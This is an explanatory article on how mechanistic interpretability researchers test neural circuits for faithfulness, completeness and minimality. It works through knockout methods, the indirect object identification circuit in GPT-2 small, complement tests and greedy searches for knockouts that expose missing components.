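# Completeness and Minimality Tests for Neural Circuits

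## What is a neural circuit, and how is one tested?

In the study of artificial neural networks, a neural circuit is a set of parts of a network that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or picking the right name to end a sentence. Researchers look for circuits in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Training doesn't reveal what each part of a network does, so a claim that some twenty parts out of several hundred produce a behaviour has to be tested. The usual test is to disable all the other parts and see whether the behaviour survives. Researchers also run completeness tests, which look for parts that the network uses for the behaviour but the circuit leaves out, and minimality tests, which look for parts of the circuit that don't contribute to the behaviour.

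### The computation graph of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector, as it changes from layer to layer, the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original code and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into one score, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. A fixed function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

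Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) add their outputs to each token's stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. It gives each token so far a weight (it "attends" to some more than others), mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the current token's stream. An MLP works on each token separately. The heads within a layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so researchers can treat each head as a separate component. Because every output goes into the same running sum, a head in the first layer can directly affect a head in the last one.

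This gives the computation graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can read its output. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports 156 nodes (144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 32,491 edges. There are so many edges because a head reads the stream in three separate ways, to determine what to look for, where to find it and what to copy, and each counts as a separate edge. Newer models have larger graphs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 1,188 heads and MLPs in Qwen3 4B. They also use a finer graph with single MLP neurons as nodes, which raises the node count into the hundreds of thousands.

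"Component" will mean a node or an edge of this graph, whichever a study works with. A circuit C is a subset of the components of the model M, together with the claim that this subset carries out a given behaviour. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, trace the term to work in which the nodes were features, meaning human-interpretable properties of the input that the network encodes, and only later studies used heads and MLPs as nodes. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They accept that the result depends on how one draws the graph and measures the recovery, so what counts as a circuit depends in good part on the test.

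### Knockouts

To see what a circuit does alone, researchers run the whole model but overwrite the output of each component outside the circuit with a value that carries no information about the task. They replace these outputs instead of removing them because later components need some input to run. This procedure is called a knockout, or ablation, and researchers commonly use three kinds of replacement value.

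The simplest replacement for a component's output is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that using zero gave noisy results. They suggest that this is because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant offset. Removing that offset can lower performance even if the component had nothing to do with the task.

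A mean knockout keeps the offset by replacing the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies between the prompts but keeps what they share. If every prompt in the set has a name in the same position, the average still encodes that a name is there, but no longer which one. A resampling knockout replaces the output with the same component's output on one other prompt, usually one that differs only slightly from the original. For verb agreement, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet", which needs a different verb.

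Hanna and his co-authors knock out edges, and their rule shows exactly what happens. Let z(u) be the output of node u in the current run and z′(u) its output on the twin prompt. Set i(e) to 1 if edge e is in the circuit and to 0 if it isn't. Each node v then receives, in place of its normal input, the sum over all edges e from an earlier node u to v of

i(e) · z(u) + (1 − i(e)) · z′(u).

This is the ordinary model on the ordinary prompt if the circuit includes every edge, and the model on the twin if it includes none. For any circuit in between, the retained components compute on a mixture of the two that never occurs in normal use. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of replacement value can also change a circuit's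 score considerably.

### The standing example: indirect object identification

The tests for completeness and minimality come from the same 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research. The study covered only one task in GPT-2 small, and later work has used much larger models and more advanced methods, but it stated the criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality together and tested one circuit against all three. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) credits the study with proposing these criteria, though it criticizes how the study applied them.

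The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

the model should continue with "Mary". John is the subject, Mary is the indirect object, and a simple procedure gets the answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, which the researchers filled with random names, places and objects.

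They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. A difference of zero means the two names are equally probable. GPT-2 small's average difference across 100,000 prompts was 3.56, and a difference of that size on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.56). The model gave the correct name the higher probability on 99.3% of prompts.

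"Interpretability in the Wild" knocks out part of the model by replacing its activations with their mean over a reference set of sentences. Every indirect object identification (IOI) prompt repeats one name, and the task depends on detecting that repetition, so averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved the information the task needs. The paper instead averages over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. It computes a separate mean for each template to keep the grammar at every position constant.

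They then worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven classes. Here is what each class does in the example sentence.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
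| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, which runs through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pass that signal on and so turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
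| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out |

The last two rows are surprising because two heads work against the right answer, and the largest class in the circuit, the backup heads, normally contributes little to the output. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when it is wrong. They found the backup heads only after a knockout, and these heads are a large part of why testing a circuit is difficult.

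### The performance score F and faithfulness

F(C) is the average performance on the task when everything outside the circuit C is knocked out. For IOI, this is the average logit difference. F(M) is the score of the whole model, with nothing knocked out. A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M).

The gap |F(M) − F(C)| for the 26-head circuit is 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's score, F(M) = 3.56, so the circuit on its own achieves 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit's nodes as heads at particular token positions, and by that count it makes up 1.1% of the total. If we count heads regardless of position, it makes up 26 of 144, or 18%.

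The researchers never knocked out the MLPs in these tests, so F(C), and therefore the 87%, is the score of 26 heads with all twelve MLPs still running. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model's logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning it now preferred "John". The circuit describes how heads move names and signals around the sentence, and it takes the MLPs' contribution as given.

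Later studies mostly rescale the score so that they can compare tasks. Hanna and colleagues report (m − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the model's performance on normal prompts, b′ is its performance on the twin prompts, and m is the circuit's performance. A circuit that scores 1 matches the model's performance on normal prompts, and one that scores 0 only matches its performance on the twin prompts. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges and a score of at least 0.85, and later papers have kept that threshold. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the smallest circuit that reaches 85%, in three models of 3–4 billion parameters and in GPT-2 small, which now serves as the small baseline. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* doesn't count anything below 85% on IOI as a circuit. The threshold is a convention,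 and the IOI circuit's 87% would only just meet it, though that figure is on Wang and colleagues' own scale, which doesn't subtract b′.

A circuit with a higher faithfulness score does not always match the model's answers more often. Geng and colleagues ranked circuits of equal size by faithfulness, measured as the similarity between the circuit's and the model's full output probabilities, and by how often they gave the same answer as the model on fresh prompts. On four language-model tasks, including IOI, the circuit with the better faithfulness score had the worse agreement in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Some of this is expected, since a small shift in probability near a tie can change the answer and a large shift elsewhere may not. But context distortion also contributes. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100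 selected wrong rankings reversed. The published IOI circuit did well on their faithfulness measure and matched the model's answer 99% of the time, so a circuit can lose a noticeable share of the logit difference and still rarely change the answer.

The circuits under study have since grown. Wang and colleagues traced heads by hand, but automated methods now score thousands of edges at once. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) describe how models of 3–4 billion parameters learn an arbitrary labelling from examples in the prompt. The main stage of their circuit consists of about ninety heads, none of which contributes much alone. They too report that the named heads by themselves reproduce the behaviour. This claim of faithfulness leaves the same gap as in the small models.

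### A model with three components

A toy model shows the gap. It has three components, A, B1 and B2. A does one half of a task, and either B1 or B2 does the other half. Having both B1 and B2 is no better than having one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits in terms of logic gates. In those terms, B1 and B2 form an OR gate, and the model adds the gate's result to that of A. Each half of the task is worth 0.5, and a knocked-out component contributes nothing.

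| Components left in place | F |
|---|---|
| A, B1 and B2 (the whole model) | 1 |
| A and B1 | 1 |
| A and B2 | 1 |
| B1 and B2 | 0.5 |
| Any one component alone | 0.5 |
| None | 0 |

Suppose a researcher proposes the circuit {A, B1}. The circuit and the full model both score 1, so the gap is zero and the circuit is as faithful as possible. But it leaves out B2, which can do half of the task by itself. A researcher who relied on the circuit would expect knocking out B1 to lower the model's score from 1 to 0.5. The score would actually stay at 1, because B2 is still there.

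Adding B2 to the circuit repairs the omission but doesn't improve the faithfulness score, which was already perfect. Adding useless components wouldn't lower the score either, since the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself, however much of it is irrelevant to the task. Removing both B1 and B2 from {A, B1, B2} halves the score, but removing either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that both are useless. A faithful circuit can therefore still be missing components or contain superfluous ones.

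## What does it mean for a circuit to be complete?

The toy circuit {A, B1} leaves out B2, and the omission shows as soon as a researcher knocks out B1 in both the circuit and the full model: the model carries on with B2, and the circuit has nothing left to do that half of the task. Wang and colleagues built their definition of completeness on this comparison. A circuit C is complete if, for every set K of components inside C, the difference

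|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

is small. C∖K means the circuit without the components in K, and M∖K means the model without them. The difference is the incompleteness score for that choice of K. Other authors use the word "completeness" for a simpler test, so it helps to call this version knockout completeness.

### Why K comes out of both

To measure F(M∖K), researchers run the model with only K knocked out. To measure F(C∖K), they knock out K and everything outside C. The two runs differ only in the components outside C, so those components are responsible for any difference in score. Comparing F(C∖K) with the score of the intact model would not show whether the circuit has omissions, because a damaged circuit usually scores lower than an intact model either way.

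The circuit {A, B1} has four subsets, so we can check the definition in full.

| K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Knocking out A produces no gap, since B2 can't do A's half of the task. Knocking out B1 does produce a gap, and one such K is enough for the circuit to fail. If we add B2, the circuit becomes the whole model, so C∖K and M∖K are the same set and every score is zero. In any network, the whole model is complete, just as it is faithful, so this criterion doesn't keep a circuit small.

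Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits, C1 and C2, that share no components. They run in parallel, and an OR operation combines their results, so either one is enough. C1 alone is perfectly faithful. But if K is all of C1, removing it leaves the circuit empty and unable to do the task, while the model still has C2 and succeeds. (Removing one component of C1 would have the same effect, because each circuit needs all of its components.) Wang and colleagues doubt that training would produce parts that are perfectly redundant across everything the model does. They think redundancy is more likely when researchers look at one narrow task, where two mechanisms with different general purposes can happen to do the same job.

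A circuit can get a good incompleteness score even if a knockout breaks it, as long as the same knockout breaks the model. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives an example. The prompts contain sums whose answers are all one too high, and the model continues the pattern, so that 3+3 gives 7. The researchers set K to one whole class of heads in their circuit, then to another. Each time, both the circuit and the model went back to ordinary addition and favoured 6. That agreement is evidence that the circuit isn't missing a substitute for either class. But it covers only two choices of K, and even with nothing knocked out, the circuit recovered 78.4% of the model's performance.

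One weakness is that F is an average over prompts. If the circuit scores too high on some prompts and too low on others, the errors can cancel and leave a small difference. Knockout completeness considers the worst K, but it still averages over prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead looks for the individual inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the model's.

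### The two extreme choices of K

If K is empty, the incompleteness score is the faithfulness gap, |F(C) − F(M)|. So if a circuit's incompleteness scores all stay within some limit, its faithfulness gap does too, which means a complete circuit is also faithful. But a faithful circuit can be incomplete, as {A, B1} is.

At the other extreme, K is the whole circuit. The score is then

|F(∅) − F(M∖C)|,

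where ∅ is the empty circuit. F(∅) is the performance left when a researcher knocks out every component, so it serves as a floor. If C is complete, removing it from the model has to bring performance down to about that floor. Researchers often use this one comparison by itself. It is called the complement test, because M∖C, the model without the circuit, is the complement of C. The toy circuit {A, B1} fails it, since B2 alone scores 0.5 and the floor is 0.

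The complement test is attractive because it needs only one knockout and a measurement of the floor. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and the full completeness test needs two measurements of F for each one. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, call the complement test a test of necessity and pair it with sufficiency, which is close to faithfulness. They point out that completeness implies both, and suggest testing for necessity and sufficiency instead because checking completeness is often intractable.

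### Who uses the complement test, and in what form

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, go further and drop knockout completeness. They argue that nobody can check every K and that a random sample is an unreliable approximation. This is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who also searched deliberately for choices of K with large gaps. Yu, Niu and colleagues instead measure how accurately the model does the task without the circuit. They credit this approach to two earlier studies, neither of which set out to test circuits of the IOI kind.

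In the older of these, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, looked for the neurons that control whether a verb is singular or plural. Their model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a hidden state along. They replaced the hidden state h with

(1 − m) · h + m · b,

where m is 1 for the selected neurons and 0 for the rest, and b holds replacement values. They trained m and b together to make the model prefer the other verb form, with a limit on the number of neurons and a penalty for disturbing other predictions. Changing about 5 of 1,300 neurons at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases. This is a relative of the complement test and differs from it in one important way: the values in b are chosen to push the model towards the other answer, whereas a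 knockout only takes information away.

The other study is nearer. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, searched GPT-2 models for the weights behind particular facts, such as that a cafe is a restaurant. Their mask m marks the weights in the subnetwork, and they run the model with the inverse mask, 1 − m, which leaves everything else. They train the mask to minimize

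D(U ‖ p),

where p is the remaining model's distribution over the next token, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. They call this the suppression criterion. It is best satisfied when the remaining model has no idea how to finish the sentence.

Yu and colleagues use nearly the same formula in DiscoGP, their method for finding circuits. For each prompt with n candidate answers y₁ to yₙ, they minimize

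−(1/n) · [log p(y₁) + … + log p(yₙ)],

where p comes from the model without the circuit. This is lowest when all the candidates are equally probable. Apart from a constant, it is Bayazit and colleagues' divergence, with the possible answers to the task in place of the whole vocabulary. Both studies build the complement test into the search, so it is no great surprise when the resulting circuits pass it, though Yu and colleagues do report accuracy on separate test prompts.

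A third form comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, whose nodes are features, which a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out of the model's activations. They take the rescaled faithfulness score and apply it to the complement:

(F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)).

The ideal score is 0. The numerator is the incompleteness score for K = C without the absolute value, and the denominator rescales it so that 1 means the model has lost no performance. Of the three formulas, this one follows Wang and colleagues' definition most directly, though it covers only a single K.

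The versions of the definition give different results when the remaining model does worse than guessing. This counts against completeness under the original definition, because F(M∖C) is some way from the floor, but it counts as success if only low performance matters. This happens in practice. On grammatical agreement tasks, such as choosing between "themselves" and "herself" after "Many girls insulted", removing one of Yu and colleagues' circuits left an accuracy of 21%. A model that picks the wrong form about four times out of five still has information about which form is right, and that information must come from outside the circuit.

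### What it misses

Performance collapses when a researcher removes a component the task requires, though that component may be only a small part of the explanation or explain hardly anything. Suppose the toy model has a fourth component, E, which prepares the input for the other three. E does neither half of the task, but without it the score is 0. Here is how three circuits score in this larger model.

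| Circuit | F(C), where the model scores 1 | F(M∖C), where the floor is 0 | Largest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 1, with K empty |
| E, A and B1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, with K = {B1} |
| E, A, B1 and B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three pass the complement test. Checking faithfulness rules out the first, since E can't do the task alone. The second is a bigger problem because it passes both tests, which take little compute, but still leaves out B2. Removing the whole circuit also removes E, which leaves B2 with no input. B2's effect is visible only when K removes B1 and leaves E in place. Faithfulness and the complement test together are therefore weaker than knockout completeness, and they are weakest in networks where much of the later computation depends on a few early parts.

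GPT-2 small appears to be such a network. When Wang and colleagues knocked out only the first MLP, the average logit difference on the IOI task changed sign, meaning the model gave the subject's name a higher logit than the correct name. A "circuit" consisting of the first MLP would pass any complement test that only checks for a collapse in performance, but it would not explain how the model picks a name. Chang and Bergen's results suggest why early layers matter so much. They looked for the smallest sets of weights that predict the next token from the current token alone, and found them concentrated in the first MLP. In a model with a billion parameters, such a set needs less than 0.2% of the weights, and removing it badly damages the model's predictions in general, so it would presumably pass the complement test for almost any task.

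The problem also shows up in how few components researchers need to remove to break a model's performance. Marks and colleagues could eliminate their model's performance on subject-verb agreement by knocking out only a few features, but explaining most of that performance took close to a hundred. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for edges. Its circuits for telling living things from objects are often large, yet knocking out the 20 highest-ranked edges brought the rescaled performance below 0.1 in all four models. The paper's interpretation of those edges as a compact necessary core seems fair, but a circuit made up of only that core would pass the complement test even though most of the mechanism was missing.

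The complement test is so easy to pass that it can't do much to tell good circuits from bad ones. When Makou and colleagues removed each of 75 circuits from models of the Pythia family, accuracy fell to 0.0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. On IOI, Yu and colleagues' best circuit gets every answer right on its own, and the model without it scores 49.2%, about what guessing between two names would give. Removing a circuit found by ACDC, an earlier automated method, leaves the model at 50.6%, so that circuit also passes the complement test, even though it scores only 51.6% on its own. Yu and colleagues replace the parts they knock out with zeros, which may lower the score of a circuit found with another kind of replacement value, but either way the complement test doesn't detect that the circuit fails at the task.

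Researchers have added controls that deal with part of this. The simplest is to remove an equal number of random components. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, reports that median IOI accuracy over eight models, with three training runs each, falls to 0.52 after cutting the circuit's edges but stays at 0.98 after cutting as many random ones. This shows that the drop depends on which edges are cut, not only on how many.

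A random control doesn't show that the circuit is specific to the task, though, because the first MLP would also pass that comparison easily. Bayazit and colleagues warn that a search based on suppression alone could find weights that are critical to all knowledge, or to producing coherent language at all, so they also require the remaining model to keep its other abilities. In their experiments on facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, they removed 1.4% of the weights that their mask covered. Perplexity, which rises as the model gives the right word less probability, went up by an average of 591 on the target facts, but changed by only −0.2 on other facts and +0.5 on ordinary text. They also restrict the search to the upper half of the network's layers, partly because the lower layers may be a prerequisite for everything else. Li and Subramani test specificity by knocking out the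 circuit for one task and measuring the drop in accuracy on each of the other tasks.

These controls are worth having and would disqualify E, but they don't help with B2. A circuit can be specific to its task and far more important than a random set of the same size, yet still leave out a component that would take over if one of its members failed.

### Is the definition itself right?

In a forum post written in the winter of 2023–24, Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin used small models much like the toy one here to raise several objections to knockout completeness.

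Their main complaint is that K is always a subset of C. Researchers remove parts from the circuit but never add any, although one would expect a test for missing parts to try adding them. In the toy model, a researcher can tell from the score of 0.5 for K = {B1} that something outside the circuit can do B1's job, but not that it is B2. This hardly matters with three components, but in a model with hundreds of heads, finding the missing parts is most of the work.

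I don't think this invalidates the definition, because testing additions without knockouts would be no better. Adding B2 to {A, B1} leaves the circuit's performance at 1. The improvement shows only in the incompleteness score, which drops to zero for every K. So we can use the definition to evaluate additions found by other means. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which presents a method for finding backup components, does this with a circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit's main components alone had an incompleteness of 0.474. Adding the method's candidates lowered that to 0.181, below the previously documented circuit's 0.300. Adding the same number of random components instead raised it slightly, from 0.474 to 0.499.

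The second objection concerns the empty K. Completeness includes faithfulness, so an unfaithful circuit is incomplete by definition, even though its bad score may have nothing to do with a missing part that anyone would want to add. Some incomplete circuits even become complete when a researcher removes a component, such as one of a pair that normally cancel each other out, which is a strange way to fix incompleteness. Strictly speaking, though, every gap does come from an omission, because only the omitted components differ between the two runs. The circuit in this example contains one member of the pair but not the other, so adding the missing one would also close the gap, and the score doesn't show which repair to make.

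The objection is stronger when the gap comes from the replacement value, as when a zero knockout removes a constant offset. The circuit then counts as incomplete, even though adding the component that supplied the offset would reveal nothing about the task.

The post's table of examples wrongly lists the empty circuit as complete. By the definition, its only incompleteness score is |F(∅) − F(M)|, because the only subset of the empty circuit is the empty set. In the example, this is |0 − 1| = 1, the worst possible score. The objections don't depend on this entry.

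Conversely, the test misses a cancelling pair that lies entirely outside the circuit, because no K drawn from inside C can separate the two components. Chang and Bergen define completeness more broadly. They call a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behaviour after some knockout anywhere in the model, and they require a complete circuit to contain every relevant parameter. This definition would catch the pair, but it requires checking even more knockouts and adds two components to the circuit that together have no net effect on the task.

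### Should an explanation include the backups?

Both versions require a complete circuit to include every backup component. In uit de Bos and Arcuschin's example, B1 suppresses B2 while B1 is intact, so B2 does nothing on an ordinary prompt. The circuit {A, B1} describes everything that happens when the model does the task, but it still fails the completeness test for K = {B1}. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin treat the requirement to include backups as a design decision that one could argue for or against.

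The informal and formal definitions of completeness seem to differ over what counts as "used". Wang and colleagues informally describe a complete circuit as one that contains all the nodes used to perform the task. In their OR example, both circuits run on every prompt, so both are used in the ordinary sense. An idle backup isn't used in that sense, but it is included under the formal definition, which covers what the model would use after a knockout as well as what it uses now.

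Whether that requirement is too strict depends on what the circuit is for. Bayazit and colleagues want to remove a fact from a model, so a backup that can still produce the fact is a failure, even if it was inactive before. Chang and Bergen want a simple subnetwork as a starting point for explaining larger circuits. They acknowledge that other parameters in the model might make the same predictions, but they need only one subnetwork that works.

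## How is the knockout that exposes a gap found?

One bad choice of K is enough to show that a circuit is incomplete, but finding it requires a search. The IOI circuit has about 67 million choices of K, and each needs two measurements of F, so testing them all would take more than four years at one second per measurement. For circuits made of edges, a full test is infeasible. A circuit with 1% of GPT-2 small's edges has about 325 edges, and the number of subsets of those edges has 98 digits. In practice, researchers search only a tiny part of the possible knockouts, so a good completeness result means little if the search was weak.

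### Random sets, whole classes and a greedy search

Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways. They drew ten subsets of the circuit at random, set K to an entire class of heads, and ran a greedy search that builds K one head at a time.

The random draws are the weakest of these. Every subset is equally likely, so a draw removes about 13 of the 26 heads on average, and only 1.4% of subsets contain seven heads or fewer. Knocking out half the circuit probably ruins the task for both the circuit and the model, so the gap would be small whatever the circuit leaves out. Ten draws are also very few. If a quarter of all subsets (some 17 million) had a large gap, ten draws would miss all of them about 6% of the time. Yu and colleagues are right to distrust random draws at this sample size.

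Researchers choose class knockouts using what they already know about the circuit. If K is a whole class, the circuit has lost a key function and should do badly, whereas the model may do well if it has substitutes outside the circuit. This is a sensible approach, but the result is partly predetermined for one class. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by knocking out the name movers, so setting K to the name movers tests the circuit on the same knockout they used to repair it.

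The greedy search works as follows.

1. Start with K empty.
2. Draw k heads at random from those still in the circuit.
3. Score each of the k heads as the next one to remove, and move the best into K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then return K.

For the full circuit, k was 10. The random pool in step 2 makes each run take a different path, and the researchers ran the procedure ten times. They also considered the intermediate sets, so a K with a high incompleteness score counted even if the run later moved on from it. According to the paper's appendix, they kept the five sets with the highest scores. The search takes little compute, because even if every run had continued until the circuit was empty, ten runs would have scored at most 2,150 candidate sets, or 0.003% of the total.

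### Which quantity does the search maximize?

The paper gives two different answers. Its main text describes a search that adds heads to K so as to maximize the incompleteness score, which would mean choosing the head v with the largest value of

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(M∖(K∪{v}))|.

But the algorithm printed in the appendix chooses the head with the largest value of

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|.

This second formula doesn't include the full model M. It measures how much the circuit's own score changes when v is removed, which the paper uses elsewhere to test minimality, so the printed formula could be a copying error.

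The larger toy model, in which E prepares the input for A, B1 and B2, shows that the difference matters. Suppose the circuit is {E, A, B1} and the search is choosing its first component.

| Component removed | Change in the circuit's score | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A search that follows the main text removes B1 and finds the gap at once. A search that follows the printed algorithm removes E, after which the circuit and the model both score 0 no matter what else is removed, so it can find the gap only if the random pool leaves E out. The printed rule favours components that everything depends on, and removing those tends to hide omissions.

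The sets that the search returned are some evidence that Wang and colleagues ran the version in the main text. Head 0.1 (layer 0, head 1, counting from zero) has the largest effect on the circuit of any head in their minimality results, yet it is in none of the four sets that the paper lists. Head 5.8, which has one of the weaker effects, is in three of them. This evidence is far from conclusive, because a head's effect depends on which other heads have already been knocked out, and Wang and colleagues kept only the best sets. Checking completeness.py, the notebook that generated the completeness plots, would settle the question. It is public in Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, the code library released with the study.

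The reported gaps are real whichever search rule produced them, because any set K with a large incompleteness score is a counterexample to completeness. The rule affects only how thorough the search was, and so how much larger the worst gap might be than those reported.

### What the search found

Random sets and whole classes all gave small incompleteness scores, and Wang and colleagues write that these results suggested the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found sets with scores of up to 3.09, so the circuit is not complete by the paper's own definition. A score of 3.09 is 87% of the model's original logit difference of 3.56, about the gap that would result if a knockout made the circuit fail completely but barely affected the model.

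It isn't obvious from the sets what is missing. The four that the paper lists are below, sorted by class.

| Heads in K | Name movers | Negative name movers | Backup name movers | S-inhibition | Duplicate token | Induction | Previous token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

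Wang and colleagues conclude that the mixture of classes makes it hard to interpret how the circuit is incomplete, and they leave the question to future work. The class knockouts missed these gaps because none of the four sets is a class.

Every set does, however, include at least one induction head and at least one previous token head, which together form one of the two routes by which the circuit detects the repeated name. The circuit has only two previous token heads, and four random sets of these sizes would all include at least one of them only about 2% of the time. So perhaps the model has other heads that help to detect the repetition when this route is damaged. I wouldn't rely much on a pattern picked out afterwards from four sets, but I would investigate it first.

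### A naive circuit fails too

Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit to test whether the criteria could tell a good circuit from a worse one. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, both previous token heads, two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate token heads. It leaves out the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would prefer it.

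Random and class knockouts expose the naive circuit easily. For many of these sets, the model without K scores much higher than the circuit without K. This is what one would expect, since the naive circuit has no backup heads and the model does. Under the greedy search, however, the two circuits have similarly large incompleteness scores. (The researchers used k = 5 for the naive circuit, which keeps the pool at the same share of the heads, so neither circuit faced a much more thorough search.)

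Completeness is not worth much here as a pass-or-fail test. Both circuits fail by a wide margin, and the size of the worst gap doesn't show that either is better. Yet the full circuit is clearly better, because its thirteen extra heads make it robust to the knockouts a researcher would be likely to try, though not to those found by a search. It seems more useful to compare how hard one has to look for a knockout that breaks each circuit. Ten random draws are enough to break the naive circuit, while the full one requires a directed search. This comparison takes more than a single worst-case number, and its fairness depends on the searches used.

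Later circuit studies have tended to avoid the search, either by using the complement test instead or by trying only one or two classes of heads. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns criteria like those of Wang and colleagues into statistical tests, and it lists as a key difference that none of its tests requires searching the space of circuits. Two other lines of work do look for worst cases, but they vary something other than K.

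### Searching over inputs

In their worst-case study, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso left the circuit whole and varied the prompts. They tested the IOI circuit and two others. The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the next two digits should be above 94. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts which parameter of a Python function comes next in the function's description.

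For each task, they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 patch prompts, which supply the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. They ran all one million pairs and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's output to the circuit's. In their main experiment, any patch prompt could be paired with any ordinary prompt. In a second experiment, they matched the prompts as earlier studies had done. For example, the paired prompts in IOI differed only in the names.

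| Circuit | Patch prompts | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The unmatched pairs are hard to interpret. For IOI, the mean divergence rises almost ninefold when the patch prompt may mention a different place and object, so most of it comes from the choice of patch. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that nothing in the published explanation of the IOI circuit depends on the place or the object, so changing them should make no difference. This is a fair way to challenge the explanation, but it also gives the circuit a mixture of two unrelated sentences, which could itself cause a bad result.

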